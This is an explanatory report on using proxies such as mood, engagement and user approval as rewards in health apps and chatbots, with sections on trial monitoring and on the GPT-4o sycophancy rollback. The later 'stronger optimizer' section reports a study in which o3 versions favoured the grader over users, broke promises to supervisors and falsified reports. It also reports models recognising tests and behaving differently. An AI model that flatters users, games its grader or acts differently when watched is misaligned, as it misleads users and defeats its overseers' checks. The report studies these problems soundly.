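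Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that the daily mood question may itself have helped people by making them more aware of how they felt. That is possible, but the trial couldn't test it because every group was asked the question. Depression scores fell 29% among people who started at 10 or above and 8% among the rest, as we would expect if many people signed up during a bad spell and then recovered on their own.

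In an unplanned analysis, tips chosen by the algorithm did better than random tips for people with mild symptoms, by 1.2 points on the PHQ-8. They had no clear advantage for people with more severe symptoms. In the Intern Health Study, notifications worked better after worse weeks. The StayWell analysis compares ways of choosing tips, while the intern trial compares notifications with silence, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, they make it risky to assume that the people who feel worst always benefit most.

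StayWell is a weak test of mood as a reward, because its algorithm seems to have barely personalized the tips. Over 60 days, people in the learning group got an average of about eight tips of each type, the same as with random choice. If the algorithm had learned that someone responded best to one type, it should have sent that type much more often, but nobody in either group got more than 18 of any type.

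Each person's algorithm learned only from that person's answers. At a 74% response rate, 60 days provide about 44 ratings. There were seven options (six types of tip or none) and three times of day, so each combination had an average of about two ratings.

### Is mood a good reward?

Mood is closer to what people want from a wellbeing app than steps or app use are. Like ADAPT's survey score, it can stay high after someone stops needing the app. If mood is the reward, a message that upsets people can lower it even if it gets them to walk. In the Intern Health Study, only the mood rating showed a negative effect of the notifications.

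But mood ratings are scarce and vary for many reasons unrelated to the app. Suppose one message improves mood by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another, a typical effect size in the Intern Health Study. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,570 mood ratings for each message. At one rating a day, one person would take more than eight years to provide them. An algorithm therefore has to pool data from many people, which makes it better at learning what works on average than what suits a particular user.

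Asking more often would provide more data but also burden participants more. StayWell participants who got feedback after every mood rating answered 76% of the questions, compared with 80% for those who got it a third of the time. WalkToJoy had a 94% response rate on its weekly surveys, but it paid people according to how much they took part and followed up missed surveys with reminders and phone calls.

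The missing ratings may also be the most important ones, since people who feel terrible may not want to answer a text about their mood. Suppose someone's mood is 7 on six days and 3 on four days, an average of 5.4. If an annoying message makes them skip the question on two of the bad days, their recorded average rises to 6.0 although they feel no better. A team could prevent this by scoring a skipped question as zero, but then getting an answer would raise the reward more than improving someone's mood would, much as in MiWaves.

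An algorithm can also raise the ratings by changing when or how people answer. StayWell asked about mood three hours after each tip, so the algorithm controlled the timing of both. If people usually feel better in the evening than at lunchtime, it would learn to send tips late in the day, even if the tips had no effect. The Intern Health Study avoided this problem by asking at a time each intern had chosen in advance.

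Even an honest mood rating may be a poor guide to longer-term wellbeing. A favorite meal might improve tonight's mood more than a reminder to start a dreaded task, though the task may matter more by the end of the month. User approval of a chatbot's answers has a similar weakness. An occasional PHQ-8 would help show whether better daily ratings accompany fewer depressive symptoms, but it is too infrequent to guide each message.

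Teams can still use mood to check an algorithm that has a different reward. An activity app could keep learning from step counts while its designers randomize whether messages are sent and compare users' mood with and without them. They would need a lot of people, because any harm to mood may be small. In the Intern Health Study, a week of notifications lowered mood by an estimated 0.03 points or so among interns at the average mood.

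## Oralytics and MiWaves: monitoring and limits during a trial

When an algorithm learns during a trial, its designers can't fully test it beforehand, because its later decision rules don't exist yet. The Oralytics algorithm revised its rules every Sunday, and the MiWaves algorithm did so every day. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can validate such an algorithm only after the trial ends. Until then they depend on limits they set in advance and on noticing faults quickly.

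The same paper sets out the framework that the two trials shared for this, with Oralytics as its example. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) added the experience from MiWaves in a later preprint, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. The journal version is *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026).

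### Red, yellow and green problems

The framework sorts problems by how much damage they do.

| Level | What is at stake | Examples of triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | People's experience of the app, or the usefulness of the data | Far too many or too few prompts; a prompt probability outside its limits; data that fail to save | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or make decisions | Missing or malformed data; a crash | Fix after any red problems |
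| Green | The accuracy of later analyses | A repair that nobody wrote down | Document it for the data analyst |

Red and yellow problems should both trigger an automatic email to the algorithm's developers and appear on a dashboard for trial staff. No deadline is more specific than "immediately". Repairs whose duration was reported took between one day and two business days.

Oralytics had less than two months to build its monitoring system, so staff checked by hand for red problems, the most serious kind, using a dashboard they reviewed once a day. Yellow problems triggered emails automatically. MiWaves had more time and automated its red checks, which sent emails to staff and all the relevant development teams.

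One of the MiWaves checks looked for anyone who got messages at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of their decision points in a week. With 14 decision points a week, that means at least 12 messages or at most two. Even if the chance of a message were 50% every time, about 1.3% of participants' weeks would meet this condition by chance, or about six cases among 122 people over four weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report that the team never detected such a problem. Perhaps the check was looser in practice than on paper, or staff dismissed the alarms as chance. Either way, the lack of reported problems is weak evidence that nobody got too many or too few messages.

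### Three fallbacks

A fallback is a procedure the team chooses in advance for when something breaks. The first fallback in Oralytics was for the phone to follow the last schedule it had stored if the server failed. Each morning, the algorithm drew up a schedule of prompts for all of a person's remaining decision points, and the phone downloaded it when the person opened the app.

The algorithm had current data only for the schedule's first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it assumed that the person's recent brushing average would stay the same and that they would not open the app. After that, every prompt had a 50% chance of being sent, regardless of the data.

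This also affected people when there was no malfunction. Someone who didn't open the app for more than two weeks moved to the 50% part of the schedule, which averaged seven prompts a week. The trial's overall rate was 34%, or about five a week. People who had lost interest in the app could therefore get more prompts than everyone else, and the burden penalty in the reward could not reduce the number.

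The second fallback was to send prompts with 50% probability when the algorithm could not produce a decision. In Oralytics this applied to the whole schedule, and in MiWaves to the current decision. Researchers can still use the data for analysis because they know the probability. But the fallback is suitable only if prompting people half the time is safe, which is a reasonable assumption for toothbrushing but would need more thought if a message could do harm.

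Third, Oralytics stored suspect data but did not use them to update the algorithm. If a MiWaves update failed, the algorithm kept its previous decision rules.

Leaving data out can also bias what an algorithm learns. When MiWaves participants traveled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the server skipped that decision point and sent the algorithm empty or duplicate data. The team excluded these cases, most of which would have had a low reward because the reward was based on engagement. Excluding them made participants look more engaged than they were. The effect was probably small, because these cases made up fewer than 3% of decision points.

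### Why every probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.8

Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt whenever the randomly drawn benefit is above zero. Oralytics and MiWaves instead converted each draw $x$ into a probability with a smooth curve, and averaged over the draws:

$$\pi=E[\rho(x)],\qquad \rho(x)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{[1+c\,e^{-bx}]^k}.$$

The positive constants $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the curve's shape. As a prompt goes from looking very harmful to looking very helpful, the fraction rises from near zero to near 0.6, and the probability rises from near 0.2 to near 0.8. The smooth curve also makes similar probabilities more likely if someone repeats the trial.

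Trella and colleagues chose the limits mainly to give later analyses enough statistical power. To estimate a prompt's effect, researchers need moments both with and without one. If outcomes are equally variable in both cases, the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the chance of a prompt. For the same precision, a 20% chance requires about 1.6 times as much data as a 50% chance, and a 1% chance requires about 25 times as much.

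The upper limit also requires the algorithm to send no prompt at an average of at least one decision point in five, however certain its estimate that prompts work.

The lower limit, by contrast, means that someone who never benefits from prompts will still get an average of at least 28 over the 140 decision points in Oralytics, or 12 over the 60 in MiWaves. Even strong evidence that prompts annoy this person can't reduce the probability below the limit. They can mute the app or leave the trial, but the algorithm can't stop prompting them altogether. In a trial, the extra prompts at least help researchers learn what works. That justification is much weaker in an ordinary health service, where a team could lower the limit to zero for people who don't want prompts.

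### What went wrong

| Trial | Fault | People affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm's server went down twice, over two days each time | 23 the first time, 24 the second | Phones used stored schedules until developers restarted the server |
| Oralytics | The algorithm could not read its database on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The 50% fallback took over; developers restarted the database but did not find the cause |
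| Oralytics | Data on app use were missing or malformed for six days, then for two | 1 each time | The algorithm did not learn from those days |
| Oralytics | The central server sent out blank schedules | Not reported | Developers fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | The algorithm had an outdated list of participants | Not reported | Developers fixed it within a day |
| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran out of memory twice | Not reported | The team added memory and a new alert |

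The first three faults add up to 109 participant-days, or about 2% of the trial (79 people for 70 days each). Trella and colleagues argue that without fallbacks, the team would have had to improvise changes to the algorithm.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff discovered that some participants were fraudulent and removed them, but did not update the algorithm's list. As a result, the algorithm gave one participant the decision meant for another. The immediate harm was probably trivial because the algorithm only decided whether to send a message, but the same fault could be dangerous in a system that adjusts medication.

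It could also corrupt the data. If participant A should have had a 30% chance of a message but got the result of participant B's 70% draw, an analyst who didn't know about the swap would use the wrong probability to weight A's outcome. This is why the framework treats an undocumented repair as a separate problem.

The severity levels did not always match the harm. Trella and colleagues classed the blank schedules as green because the algorithm was working and the fault was in the server that distributed its schedules. But the blank schedules left some people without the prompts they were supposed to get, which sounds like a red problem. Automatic alerts did not catch it; staff noticed on the dashboard that few people had any prompts scheduled.

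Similarly, Oralytics recorded no red problems, even though an engineering fault made seven participants' data unusable. An alert for data that fail to save may miss data that are saved incorrectly. Faults affect participants and analysts whichever component fails, so it would be better to classify faults by their effects.

### Rules set before the trial

Oralytics had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which requires researchers to register a trial in advance. Trella and colleagues explain that the algorithm is part of the registered intervention, so changing it during the trial would make it hard to know what the trial had tested. Researchers can still make repairs that restore the intended behavior, such as correcting the MiWaves participant list.

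But registration may not specify the details that matter most. The Oralytics entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes an algorithm that raises the chance of a prompt when prompts seem to improve brushing. As posted in November 2022, it includes neither the probability limits nor the penalty for burden, whose weights the team changed after a pilot the following year. The team did fix the reward before the main trial. That prevents anyone from switching midway to a measure that makes the results look better, but it also means a poor reward stays in place until the end.

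Ethics boards at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Michigan approved the two trials' protocols and consent procedures. Funders can add oversight. NIDCR, the dental research institute that supported Oralytics, bases its advice on safety monitoring on a study's risk and complexity (*Tool Summary Sheet*, 2026). Reviewers can ask whether a proxy is plausible, and the MiWaves registry entry, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults*, describes an algorithm that responds to engagement. But approving a protocol does not test whether more engagement leads to less cannabis use.

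A fixed end date limits the damage from a poor reward. Each person's participation ended after 70 days in Oralytics and 30 in MiWaves, whatever the algorithm had learned. Trella and colleagues classify it as a red problem when the system fails to recognize that someone has left the trial. A commercial app usually has no such end date, so its algorithm can optimize for the wrong target for years. But a 30-day trial can't detect harm that takes months to appear.

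### When the system works as designed

The monitoring framework can detect missing data, crashes and, if someone compares the right records, wrong assignments, but it can't detect a poor proxy. Suppose MiWaves messages got people to check in more often but also led them to use more cannabis. The algorithm's reward would rise, and nobody would get an alert, because the algorithm would still receive valid data, keep every probability within its limits and update on time.

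Trella and colleagues define a learning failure as a technological fault, such as malformed data, and exclude "logical factors" such as bad starting assumptions or changes in the population. The journal version makes this boundary clearer than the preprint did. The narrow definition makes automatic checks practical, but someone has to look for the excluded problems separately.

The Oralytics prompts that arrived after people had brushed were a problem of this kind. Comparing the prompt schedule with the toothbrush records during the trial could have revealed it. Researchers later used the records to develop *SigmaScheduling*, which placed decision points before brushing in at least 70% of cases.

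A team could catch a poor proxy with an outcome-based stopping rule that pauses the algorithm if the outcome the app is meant to improve worsens by a set amount. MiWaves collected the data needed for such a rule, so during the trial the team could have compared reported cannabis use after a message with reported use after no message.

Such a rule would catch only fairly large effects. If people completed 77% of the 7,320 planned check-ins and reported using cannabis at half of those, the comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point rise in that share by the end of the trial. Halfway through, the rise would have to be five or six points for the same chance of detection. The team would also need a strict threshold for stopping, because testing the data ten times at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of trials where messages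 had no effect.

The comparison would also miss any harm from the app as a whole, since the trial had no control group. If the rule did pause the algorithm, the 50% fallback would keep sending the suspect messages. The app should instead send none until the team has investigated.

Neither trial appears to have used an outcome-based stopping rule. The published checks for both trials cover prompts, data and software, but include no threshold for worse brushing or heavier cannabis use. According to its registry entry, Oralytics also had no data monitoring committee, a group that reviews a trial's results as they come in and can recommend stopping it. That seems reasonable because the app's worst likely effect is an annoying message about toothbrushing. The case for a stopping rule is stronger in MiWaves, where the reward could rise while people used more cannabis.

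## ChatGPT: user approval and time spent as measures of benefit

A health app chooses from a short list of prompts to change one behavior. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot, writes a new reply to every message, on subjects as different as computer code and marriage problems. No sensor records whether a reply benefited the user, so OpenAI also has to train on proxies, including whether users like the reply. In April 2025, the company gave user approval more influence over GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days.

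### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models after the initial stages. The model writes replies, which are scored with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

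The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this sycophancy. The company didn't disclose how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

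Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, for example, that someone asks about a bad business plan, and a frank reply earns 3 points more reward than a flattering one. Three changes each shift the comparison 1.2 points toward flattery. The frank reply still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.6 and training starts to favor it. A team that tested the changes one at a time would not see this reversal.

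OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

### Why the tests looked good

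Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as math and coding, has experts try the model, and checks its safety. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

The automated tests generally looked good, but none in the release process measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good because the people who tried the new model liked it. That result added little information, since a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them. The Oralytics team avoided this problem by training its algorithm on one measure and comparing versions of it on another. OpenAI could have done the same with a measure that flattery is less likely to improve, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a week later.

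Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the quantitative results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B test results are good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes add checks that don't depend on what users like. Another change, described in the company's first account, was to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. This still measures user approval, only over a longer period, so it helps only if people eventually tire of replies that do them no good.

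### The case for approval and return visits

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. On this view, the company's interests match its users', because people who get real help will want more of it and may subscribe.

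For practical tasks this is a good argument. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within minutes whether it works, and can switch to another product if it doesn't. New tasks also keep coming up, so a helpful assistant doesn't make itself unnecessary the way LowSalt4Life might. Thumbs ratings are informative here too because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

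User approval and time spent are weaker measures of benefit when people can't easily check the reply, as when they ask for advice about a quarrel and describe only their own side. They are weaker still when success should mean needing the chatbot less. A count of daily users doesn't distinguish someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else from someone who uses it every day at work.

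Return visits also have commercial value whether or not they help the user. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users in a discussion of growth that also covers advertising. OpenAI does not describe return visits as a training reward, but it examines usage patterns in A/B tests, so those patterns can influence which model it releases.

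### Four weeks of ChatGPT use

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomized trial of how chatbot use affects people's social lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The groups differed in two respects:

- **Interaction mode:** text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.
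- **Conversation type:** open-ended, non-personal or personal.

The four outcomes were loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), had described the impact of voice on wellbeing as "highly nuanced" and dependent on people's initial state and total use. The revised result better summarizes what randomization showed.

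Modest effects are still possible. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would raise that chance, while correcting for several comparisons would lower it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but nobody randomized the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends, or lonely people may use the chatbot more because they have more free evenings. The same uncertainty applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly encouraging some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

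The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because everyone used it. Average results can also hide harm to a few users. Phang and colleagues analyzed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. Suppose a new model lowers wellbeing by one standard deviation in 1% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A university can't easily run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could if it asked users about their wellbeing in its A/B tests. Analyzing its heaviest users separately could make the harm easier to detect.

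### More likeable, but no better for health

A larger trial tested more directly whether the chatbots people like are good for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the chatbot used relationship-building behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion or showing interest in the user.

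The trial varied the model's warmth with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. A multiplier λ sets the pattern's strength, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behavior) to +1 (very warm). The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

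The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with people who used relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). The first five rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference (95% CI where reported) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 (5.35 to 9.45) |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 (3.42 to 7.46) |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
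| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combines measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. The confidence interval for emotional health excludes even half of the 0.15 average benefit that von Lützow and colleagues found for adaptive mental health interventions. So a developer who chose the warmer chatbot because people found it more engaging would not have detectably improved users' health.

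The timing of the ratings also matters. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points higher on engagement. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired somewhat of the warm models and grew to like the cool ones. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, when warmth appeals most. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should therefore reduce the error, but it wouldn't remove it, because people still found the warmer models more engaging after a month.

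Asking people how helpful a chatbot is, instead of how much they like it, may help more than waiting. People did not rate relationship-seeking models as more helpful, which fits the lack of any health benefit. People who discussed emotional topics liked the chatbot slightly more than those who discussed policy (by 2.08 points) but found it less helpful (by 4.34 points), and their emotional health was slightly worse after a month (by 0.06 standard deviations). In both comparisons, a helpfulness rating would have been a better guide than a likeability rating. The health difference is small, though, and two comparisons in one trial are not enough to show that helpfulness is a safe target. A model trained to seem helpful might learn to sound confident.

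A developer who judged benefit by users' mood would also have been misled. People felt 2.53 points more positive after talking to the warmer models, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better health.

The trial is also relevant to OpenAI's argument about return visits, because both relationship-seeking models and emotional conversations increased people's wish for AI companionship without improving their health. Wanting to come back is therefore not good evidence of benefit in this setting. But participants had scheduled sessions, so the trial measured what they wanted, not whether they would have returned on their own. We also can't infer much from a wish for companionship about why people reopen ChatGPT for practical tasks, such as fixing a formula.

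Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at ending conversations rose while their liking fell. But sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show both if the two were independent. The randomized comparison is better evidence, and it suggests one extra person with this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

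Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting (λ = 0.5), and people liked the warmest setting less. The researchers also scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. These results suggest that a developer who adjusted warmth to increase engagement would move from 0.28 toward 0.5 and stop there because engagement falls beyond that point, regardless of the effect on users' health.

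### Personalized advice at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind researchers studied a different feature, personalization, in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's had access to their answers to a long survey, and the third's had no personal information.

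The team measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they relied on its suggestions, how much they disclosed, and whether they regretted it. In one test of reliance, the team asked people for plausible new uses of a household item and checked whether they accepted impossible suggestions from the AI. These measures can reveal risks that a satisfaction score misses. For example, someone may be very satisfied with a chatbot because they have stopped questioning it.

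Perceived closeness, competence and usefulness changed mostly with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. Personalization affected how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice, with different effects for the two methods. Seeking advice from the AI could also affect people's stated willingness to seek it from other people. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, changes over the five days may partly reflect answering the same questions every day.

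In a two-day pilot with 119 people, researchers read the conversations and saw the model escalating the emotional content, a problem these scores could easily have missed. They changed the model's instructions before the main trial. OpenAI's expert testers had also used the model and noticed something the metrics missed, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe experiments on how AI advice affects people's relationships. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately in a conflict, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure lowered people's satisfaction with human interaction. Some of the harm here may fall on a friend or partner who never rates the reply.

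### How a chatbot differs from a health app

The Oralytics algorithm chooses between sending a prompt and sending nothing, and PEARL's chooses among 12 options. A chatbot's options are practically unlimited. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point, a 100-word reply could take $10^{100}$ forms. Researchers can't randomize each possible reply and estimate its effect, as they do with prompts in a micro-randomized trial, or keep each reply's probability between 20% and 80%.

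Researchers can instead randomize a general feature of the replies. Kirk and colleagues' trial reduced the enormous range of possible replies to a single number, λ, which controlled warmth and stayed fixed for each participant. A micro-randomized version could draw a new λ for every conversation and measure how the person feels the next day. That would show the short-term effect of warmth, but not the effect of a month of it.

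A chatbot also lacks an agreed target. Oralytics can use two minutes of brushing as its target because dentists recommend it. No similar standard exists for a conversation about whether to leave a partner, and the same person may want comfort tonight and a plan tomorrow. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should help people think through such a decision without making it for them. A reply can follow this policy without improving the decision, and any improvement is hard to measure because nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out.

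Developers can also have experts evaluate the replies. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations. Expert scores are probably harder to raise with flattery than user ratings, but they don't measure what happens to the person afterward.

Language-model health coaches, such as Fitbit's, fall between a chatbot and a JITAI. Their replies are open-ended, but a tracker can record sleep and steps after the conversation. Experts can score a coach's advice for accuracy, safety and how well it fits the person's data. These scores are useful because bad medical advice can cause harm long before it affects step counts, but a coach could score well on all three without making its users more active. To test whether the coach helps, researchers would have to give everyone the same tracker, randomize access to the coach, and measure activity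 or health after several months.

The choice of comparison group can also decide whether a chatbot looks beneficial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes several studies:

| What researchers compared with an AI companion | Result |
|---|---|
| Watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based AI assistant | The companion relieved loneliness more |
| Talking to a human stranger | Similar relief |
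| Texting every day with a randomly assigned human peer | The human peer reduced loneliness more |
| Not being assigned the app (six weeks, wellness-oriented companion, college population) | Wellbeing improved more with the companion |

In the comparison with human peers, the pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, which could have affected the result. The six-week study is the most encouraging for developers, but people given a wellness app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) partly addressed this problem by assigning its 183 participants to either use a chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days.

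### A stronger optimizer

Training a language model can optimize a proxy much more strongly than a contextual bandit does. A hypothetical example illustrates how stronger optimization magnifies whatever the proxy gets right or wrong.

Suppose the approval $A$ that a reply earns is the sum of how much it helps, $H$, and how much it flatters, $F$. Flattery does some harm, so the benefit to the user is $B=H-\tfrac12F$. If $H$ and $F$ vary independently around zero in a bell curve, the expected benefit of a reply with approval $A$ is

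$$E[B\mid A]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(F)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(F)}\,A.$$

The next table shows the average benefit of picking the most approved reply from a set, compared with picking one at random. $H$ has a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| Replies to choose from | Flattery varies as much as help (SD 1) | Flattery varies twice as much (SD 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
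| 12 | +0.58 | −0.73 |
| 1,000 | +1.15 | −1.45 |

Approval and benefit are defined the same way in both columns, but the systems differ in how much room they have to flatter users. An app that picks from a dozen messages vetted by its designers has little room, so approval might work well as a measure of benefit. A model that can write anything may have a lot, and if so, training that selects harder for approval will produce worse results.

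In this example the model drifts toward whatever earns approval. A capable model can also learn to work out what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether training makes models favor what the grader rewards when users or developers want something else.

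This is hard to observe directly, because a model that follows users and a model that follows the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The team separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as fictional memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one harmless style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
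2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that use the style in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $q$ the share in the copy that believes users prefer it. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

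$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A model with a fixed habit of using the style uses it equally often in both copies, so the difference is zero. A positive difference means the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority described in the documents.

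The team then tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep that promise or break it in order to finish the task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
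|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version nearly always kept its promise when honesty was rewarded, but usually broke it when finishing the task was rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports, had similar results.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also shifted more toward the grader's preferred style. One of them shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

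There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to ChatGPT. They come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two. "Users" meant programmers in general, not people asking for advice. The method also does not reliably detect models that favor users. When the team deliberately trained a model to please users, the measure showed it favoring users on short Python tasks but slightly favoring the grader on the other three sets. The change during training is therefore better evidence than the absolute level at any one stage.

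If conversational models develop the same tendency, it would weaken the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. A model that recognizes such a test could answer frankly there and flatter users wherever it expects approval to count. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized a test of this kind and chose the users' side because they expected graders to reward it. They also cite a finding that a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Checking back with ordinary users weeks later to ask how they are doing would make it harder for a model to tell which conversations count as a test.

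## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term goal

Like designers of health apps and chatbots, medical researchers care about outcomes that arrive too late to be useful. A cancer trial may count how many tumors shrink instead of waiting to count deaths. Statisticians call this kind of substitute a *surrogate outcome*, and their work on when to trust one also applies to rewards.

### The Prentice criterion

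The usual starting point is a criterion from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He calls a measure a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Correlation between the two is not enough. The main condition is that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing which treatment they got tells us nothing more about their outcome. For a proxy $S$ and a later outcome $Y$,

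$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S),$$

where $A$ is 1 with prompts and 0 without. Prentice wrote the condition for the rate of events such as deaths over time, but the idea is the same. The proxy must also predict the outcome, so $P(Y\mid S)\neq P(Y)$. A further condition excludes treatments whose various effects on the proxy happen to cancel out in the outcome.

It is easy to see why this works for a yes-or-no proxy such as opening an app. Let $r_1$ be the success rate among people who open it and $r_0$ the rate among those who don't. If prompts leave both rates unchanged, then

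$$\text{effect on success}=(r_1-r_0)\times\text{effect on openings}.$$

If the success rate is 30% with an opening and 10% without one, prompts that raise openings by 50 percentage points raise success by 10 percentage points. The team could measure the increase in openings and multiply it by 0.2, the difference between the two success rates, to estimate the increase in success.

The condition is hard to meet because the treatment's whole effect on the long-term goal has to pass through the proxy. A prompt violates it if it annoys people, or if it helps people who read it but never open the app.

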